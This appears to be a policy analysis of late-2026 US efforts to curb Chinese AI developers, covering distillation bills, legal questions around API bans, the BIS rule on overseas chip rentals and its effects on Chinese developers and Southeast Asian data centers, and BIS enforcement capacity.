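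The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 provides another kind of sanction, for significant theft of trade secrets, but it is unclear whether distillation qualifies. Replies that a company sells to any paying customer are hard to call secret, though the case is stronger for reasoning that the company deliberately hides. Toner thinks distillation could count as taking trade secrets to the extent that it recreates a competitor's training data. IAPS wants Congress to settle the matter by declaring that distillers named under the House bill have engaged in trade secret theft.

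Prosecutors could also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Center for Data Innovation says campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to defeat access controls probably violate the act, but doubts that existing laws are enough against operations of this size. American prosecutors would also have trouble arresting engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou.

None of these bills would make model companies verify their customers' identities. The 2024 proposal to require such checks by cloud providers probably did not cover APIs, and the executive order behind it that is still in force concerns infrastructure. Requiring model companies to check their customers would therefore take a new executive order or a law.

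It would also be hard to decide which customers to check. For a rented cluster, the government can set a high threshold and exempt nearly everyone. Distillers spread their work over so many accounts that each one looks small. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June involved about 1,150 exchanges per account over six weeks. At the 4,000 tokens per reply and $25 per million tokens assumed earlier:

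1,150 × 4,000 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $115

A rule covering only customers who spend more than $1,000 a month would have missed the average account in that campaign. A much lower threshold would cover a huge number of hobbyists and small businesses. Companies would do better to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, and check the identities behind suspicious groups. Both distillation bills would help by giving companies a way to share such information with Commerce. IAPS points out that under the House bill, antitrust and privacy law could still impede companies from sharing information with each other.

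### Are a model's replies protected information or speech?

An exception in IEEPA could protect some API use. The president cannot use the law to ban the import or export of "information or informational materials", a category that includes books, films and news. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. An American AI company could argue that its model's replies are information too.

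The Treasury has a fairly good answer, because its sanctions regulations generally do not protect material that did not fully exist when the parties made the deal, and a model writes its reply after the customer asks for it. In 2011, a federal appeals court accepted this distinction in the case of an American engineer who had provided custom software to Iranian customers. This approach protects the sale of a finished book but may not protect writing one to order. A court could still decide that the distinction makes little sense for a chatbot, particularly if the customer only wants a summary of public facts.

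An export license would avoid this problem, because ECRA has no equivalent exception. The First Amendment would still apply. In a challenge to export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment protects computer source code. Whether a chatbot's replies count as anyone's speech is less certain. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI.

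The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so DeepSeek could not invoke them from China. But Anthropic or OpenAI could claim a right to communicate with foreign customers. The government would reply that it was restricting particular companies' access to a commercial service, regardless of the content of the model's responses.

In 2010, the Supreme Court let the government ban expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The Court stressed the national security interest but limited its decision to foreign terrorist groups. By analogy, the government would have a better case for cutting off a developer that works with China's military than for cutting off everyone in China. The two distillation bills carry less legal risk than a general API ban because they punish fake accounts and unauthorized copying.

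The language of theft also raises the question of who owns the data in AI systems. Johnson notes that this is contentious, and American developers trained their own models on a great deal of other people's writing. The bills mostly avoid this dispute because they require the government to prove only that an American company had the right to control access to its model, not that it owns the model's replies.

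### Which models count as "frontier"?

A ban on access to frontier models needs a test for which models are frontier, and every test has problems. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is easy to apply if the developer reports its computing honestly, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing. DeepSeek's V3, for example, was useful and influential, though its training took only about a thirtieth of that amount by the usual rule of thumb. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but they go out of date quickly and a developer can train a model to do well on them.

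The distillation bills protect every "closed-source" model that has terms of service, not only "frontier" models. This rule is simple, but it covers a small company's customer service bot as well as Claude. Its breadth matters less in a law that punishes large campaigns, because nobody is likely to create 25,000 accounts to copy a weak model. It would matter much more in a license requirement, because the owner of every closed model would have to screen its customers.

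BIS could instead name the covered models and update the list every few months. The companies would then know exactly what the law required. But a new model might be available for weeks before BIS added it, unless its developer had to notify the agency before release.

### Models that anyone can download

An API ban also cannot stop Chinese developers from using models with public weights. They can download American open models, and several of the best open models are Chinese. A ban therefore deprives them only of the capabilities of the best closed models that open models lack.

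That difference may still be valuable. IAPS reported in spring 2026 that the British government estimated leading Chinese open models were about eight months behind the American frontier and thought frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead means models four times as capable. Distillers also paid for access to closed models and went to great trouble to hide it, which suggests that the open models were not good enough for them.

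A ban protects less if open models catch up with closed ones. The AI Diffusion Rule sensibly exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one. A law on API access could do the same, so that companies would not have to refuse customers who could run a better open model on their own machines.

### Harmless customers and lost revenue

Most people who would lose access under a broad ban have no interest in distillation. Toner warned that many measures against it would also flag legitimate activity and make American products harder to use. Some measures could make American companies less competitive, especially if customers can get a nearly equivalent model from a Chinese company without answering any questions.

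Supporters can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse customers in China, so a legal ban would cost the two companies little more. Companies with looser rules would bear most of the extra losses, and a single standard would stop them from profiting when a competitor turns a customer away.

Punishing only distillers should cost even less. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the House bill would affect very few people or companies. It puts American businesses' costs well below $214 million a year, the level at which a burden on the private sector counts as significant under Congress's rules. The estimate doesn't cover a general API ban, which would require companies to check far more customers.

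A compulsory ban would also change how companies treat uncertain cases. Today Anthropic can give a customer the benefit of the doubt, or make an exception for a researcher in Hong Kong. Civil penalties under the EAR generally do not require proof that a company knew it was breaking the rules. If an API ban worked the same way, a company could owe a fine because a Chinese developer had used a stolen American account. Many companies would then reject anyone who looked risky, including Chinese citizens who live in Europe. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting companies that carry out reasonable checks and writing exceptions for individuals and academic researchers.

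## What the restrictions have done and what they cost

A week after the November rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule and that another, Moonshot, was preparing for long delays. In the version The Business Times carried on November 26, 2026, people familiar with the matter said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expected that interval to grow to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing, which would delay its next major model, Kimi K4, until around mid-2027.

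### How good is the evidence of delay?

Unnamed sources describe two American measures that affected the same companies within six weeks of each other. Anthropic announced its newest defenses against distillation on October 12, and the BIS rule took effect on November 19.

The rule is unlikely to explain why Z.ai missed its November date, because it had been in force for only a week and lets data centers continue existing rentals until February 17, 2027. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish training the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year, but the same source said the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Large training runs also slip for ordinary technical reasons, so one late model is weak evidence about the effect of either the rule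 or the safeguards.

The Moonshot estimate is a worst-case forecast. The rule does not cut off all overseas computing, because BIS can approve licenses and data centers can provide smaller amounts without a license. But the forecast is plausible. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of Kimi K3. Besides dropping its $150 million deal in Indonesia, Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Large rentals in Europe would still require a license, since the requirement applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States.

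Moonshot has responded to the distillation defenses by distilling different models. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the defenses had slowed its work, and that new releases from Google and Meta had become attractive substitutes for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The defenses therefore don't seem to have stopped Moonshot from distilling American models.

Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If the company's assessment of its own product is right, better engineering can partly make up for a shortage of computing power.

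### Southeast Asia

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data center operators should comply with the US rule on AI chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The week before, he had said Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The government was also preparing an advisory for operators about companies on the US blacklist (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

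Malaysia has a lot to lose. It approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data center investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Data centers and cloud services made up nearly 44% of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026.

Approvals may have slowed before the rule. They came to 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of the year, or about 48 billion a quarter. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) gives 123.5 billion for the first nine months, which leaves about 28 billion for the third quarter. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, but the drop means that weak approvals in 2027 would not prove that the rule had reduced them. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns.

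There is no public count of how much of the region's capacity depends on Chinese customers. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, uses known owners and tenants to estimate that 32% of the working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is more than 45%. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share across all four countries would be 63%.

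Thailand approved a $24.8 billion ByteDance project this year to add servers for TikTok, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The rule's exemption for recommender systems would not by itself free this project from licensing, because Thailand is one of the five countries with their own license requirement.

Banks share the risk because Southeast Asian operators borrow heavily. Since 2023, data centers in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which several banks make together. Southeast Asian banks provided 31% of that, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Garcia Herrero could identify only $3.6 billion in loans from Chinese and Southeast Asian banks to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from China-linked sources, but she considers this an underestimate because the data are scarce. Lenders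 have become more careful. When a company with many Chinese clients at its Malaysian data center tried to extend its loans, the lenders delayed while they investigated, according to Yicai Global.

Ronit Jain, who runs the computing marketplace Liquid Compute, says in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) that Asian neoclouds with Chinese customers have excess capacity and are trying to sell it to American buyers. On his company's index, the price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24.

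That drop is weak evidence of distress. Jain said prices had begun falling in October, before BIS issued the rule, and a B300 still cost 58% more to rent than it had a year earlier. An operator with 1,000 B300s rented continuously would lose about $4.6 million a year from the lower price, on revenue of $63 million. It would lose far more if it couldn't find a replacement tenant, and Jain did not name any company that had found one. He also has a business interest in the idea that operators need a marketplace.

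### Nvidia and the American cloud companies

Nvidia had started to limit its customers' Chinese business before BIS acted. In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud providers to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China (Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nscale would have failed that test on its 2025 results, since one ByteDance subsidiary supplied 73% of its revenue. After BIS announced the rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

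Nvidia may have gone further than the rule requires. A senior industry insider told Yicai on November 28 that the company had notified partners, including Dell and Supermicro, that it would temporarily suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If the suspension covers every buyer, it also affects American companies that the rule exempts from the country-based license. The claim comes from one unnamed person, but a pause would make sense while Nvidia works out which customers qualify.

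The large American cloud companies could gain from their exemption and may take over space that Chinese tenants leave. But in November President Trump announced a separate plan to restrict American companies from building data centers overseas. Xinhua reports that the Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates about 36% of the largest American cloud companies' overseas capacity could move to the United States, which could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity. Kenanga thinks a complete withdrawal is less likely because of power shortages at home, foreign regulations and the need to be near users. The plan's details are unsettled, but it gives investors another reason to wait, which will make the effects of the chip rule harder to isolate.

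### Beijing's response

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" the day after BIS announced it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also said it hoped to resolve the dispute through talks. Neither ministry said in its statement what the countermeasures would be.

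Both ministries complained that the United States was interfering in trade between China and other countries. That describes the rule fairly, since it can stop a Malaysian company from serving a Chinese one inside Malaysia. American officials would reply that US law applies to the chips wherever they are, and that the Malaysian company accepted this when it bought them.

BIS announced the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026, ABC News reported. The US-China trade truce ends on January 10, 2027. Garcia Herrero expects the future of Southeast Asia's data centers to depend on the talks before then, and notes that China's dominance of rare earths and other critical minerals gives it great leverage of its own. The rule could therefore change before many data centers receive their first license decision.

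### Should Chinese companies be able to rent the chips?

Supporters of the restrictions, including Representative Mike Lawler, the House China committee and the think tank IAPS, see renting cloud compute as a way around the chip controls. Their case is strongest if a shortage of computing power is the main constraint on Chinese developers.

One argument for allowing rentals is that the provider keeps control over access. In their 2023 proposal for identity checks, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that regulating access to computing is more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time. They wanted the government to use that control selectively and were not defending every rental. Another argument is commercial. A customer in Malaysia who rents computing pays a company that buys American chips, while one who is turned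 away may spend the money on Chinese chips.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known advocate of the argument about Chinese chips, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the export controls had been a failure and had spurred Chinese companies to develop faster. He was talking mainly about chip sales, and Nvidia profits from both sales and rentals, but the same reasoning applies to a ban on renting. The industry insider who spoke to Yicai expects the November rule to speed up China's chip industry too. He predicts that Chinese companies will build new data centers with domestic servers next year, even if they are slower and less profitable, because no large internet company will risk falling behind.

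Chinese developers' rentals of computing abroad are good evidence that a shortage of computing holds them back. Alibaba reportedly prepaid billions of dollars for chips abroad, which it would have had little reason to do if it had enough at home. Computing rented abroad makes up an estimated 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures Garcia Herrero cites. About two-thirds of the overseas demand is in Southeast Asia. She concludes that China would mainly lose capacity for training models if it lost this access.

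Nick Corvino, by contrast, estimates for ChinaTalk that the chips inside China could handle all the country's training several times over. But those chips belong to many companies, which probably use most of them to serve users or run experiments. A developer needs thousands of fast, connected chips at the same time, and Moonshot could be very short of those even if the country has plenty. The shortage therefore seems real for some developers, but the national totals do not show that it is the main limit on all of them.

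**Can Chinese chips replace the rented ones?** Probably not soon. Garcia Herrero puts Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55% to 75% below the H100 in performance, so each does the work of between a quarter and a little under half of an H100. The table shows how many such chips it would take to replace the rented computing, using King's lower limit and ChinaTalk's central estimate:

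| Rented computing to replace | Chips at 45% of an H100 | Chips at 25% of an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 670,000 H100-equivalents | 1.5 million | 2.7 million |
| 1.03 million H100-equivalents | 2.3 million | 4.1 million |

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Output has probably grown since, and Huawei is one of several Chinese makers. But even a much larger output would take years to fill this gap, and China already plans to use those chips in its domestic data centers.

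More demand for Chinese chips does not immediately produce more of them either. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has limited capacity, and AI companies must compete for it with makers of phone and car chips. If Chinese AI chips already sell out, turning renters away from US clouds will at first raise the chips' price more than their output. Huang's argument is strongest over several years, because guaranteed customers could help pay for new factories and better software.

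Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center, which uses Chinese chips. This may make it less vulnerable than Moonshot to losing foreign computing, but Reuters' source still expected the new restrictions to delay GLM-5.5.

A Chinese company could get around the rule only by switching to a cloud that uses other chips. Chen Jingwei, a data center expert quoted by Yicai, expects some Southeast Asian operators to find customers outside China and others to adopt alternatives such as Chinese chips, though he says these still need time to mature. Huawei and Alibaba already have cloud operations in Thailand. Losing Southeast Asia's data centers to Chinese suppliers would seriously hurt American chipmakers in the long term, but operators have little reason to switch while American chips are better and American buyers want the space.

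**How much would a delay matter?** Chinese developers are close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, judging by benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither comparison includes models that American companies have built but not released.

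If Moonshot's next major model came six months late and American progress continued as before, its gap with American developers could grow from three months to about nine. If frontier capabilities double every four months, as the British government estimated, they multiply by about 2.8 in six months. The delay would have a large effect on Moonshot, but a smaller one on China's overall position if Alibaba, DeepSeek or another developer released a strong model in the meantime.

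The narrow gap does not show whether rentals helped Chinese developers catch up, because those developers also distilled American models and improved their own methods during the same period. Supporters of the rule can argue that rentals helped close the gap, while critics can argue that Chinese developers closed it despite years of export controls. Release dates over the next year should be more informative, especially if companies that depended on foreign chips slow down and the others do not.

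Rentals give the United States leverage if it can credibly stop them. Moonshot's expected delay suggests that it can, because a company that had bought the same number of chips would have kept using them. But before the rule, the government had little control over ordinary commercial rentals in Malaysia. The data center's operator could have closed an account at any time but had no reason to turn away a paying customer.

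The leverage is also limited because a developer can download a finished model before losing access. And an operator's control depends on how trustworthy the operator is, which is the worry in the Megaspeed case.

The strongest argument for licensed rentals is that BIS can now attach conditions to them. It could approve a cluster for a Chinese bank's customer service model and refuse one for a developer that works with the military, or allow enough computing to be useful but too little for frontier training. A Chinese company that broke the terms would risk losing access. If BIS refuses nearly every application, Chinese developers will have strong reason to fund replacements for American chips instead of depending on them. A total cutoff makes most sense if the next year or two of AI development will matter much more than the state of China's chip industry in five years. In a longer competition,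 the US has more reason to keep Chinese customers and limit what they can do.

Much of the lost revenue belongs to companies outside the United States, although Nvidia earned money on the chips. For now, the overall loss could be small because computing capacity is scarce. An American customer can take over a cluster in Johor without moving it, and Nvidia can sell a chip meant for Malaysia to someone else. Lost revenue would be a stronger argument against the restrictions if the shortage ended, because operators would then struggle to replace Chinese tenants.

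### Can BIS enforce the rule?

BIS is a small agency for this job. It had $122 million for enforcement when Kessler testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026, and he said the agency was spread too thin. The Alibaba subsidiary Apex alone reportedly prepaid $4.2 billion for computing in Southeast Asia, about 34 times that budget. Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*, requests $301 million for enforcement, which would increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and those overseas from 25 to 65.

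The table shows the budget of the whole agency, which also issues licenses and protects technology supply chains.

| Fiscal year | Stage | Budget | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | BIS request | $303 million | 830 |
| 2026 | Enacted by Congress | $235 million | – |
| 2027 | BIS request | $450 million | 1,077 |
| 2027 | Senate bill | $414.2 million | – |

The 2026 request comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), and the enacted amount from Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* says the new request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents in the United States and 38 specialized engineers to assess items for licensing and testify in criminal cases. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies,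 2027* would provide most of the requested money, increasing funding 76% over 2026.

This would be a sharp change from the agency's slow growth. Its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term staffing plan. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million, 10.5% of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

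Overseas staff matter most for this rule because someone has to visit data centers and check the chips there against the records. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* says a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The 40 additional overseas positions Kessler requested could make a large difference there, but officers still need the host government's cooperation. Malaysia's proposed monitoring law could help by giving Malaysian officials access to the data centers. Visits would be better for finding missing hardware than for identifying remote users, since an inspector can count chips but needs contracts and access records to learn who uses them.

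BIS must also decide license applications quickly enough for the rule to work as written. Soon after Trump returned to office in 2025, the agency told its licensing officers to stop processing applications, and the pause lasted months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS processed fewer licenses that year, which a person familiar with the agency also blamed on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.

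The November rule will bring in more applications, including some for ordinary shipments to Malaysian or Brazilian companies with no Chinese customers. A similar delay would leave those companies without chips, and operators with existing Chinese customers without an answer by the February deadline. Operators that hide their customers would not apply for licenses, so BIS needs investigators to find them as well as licensing officers to process applications.
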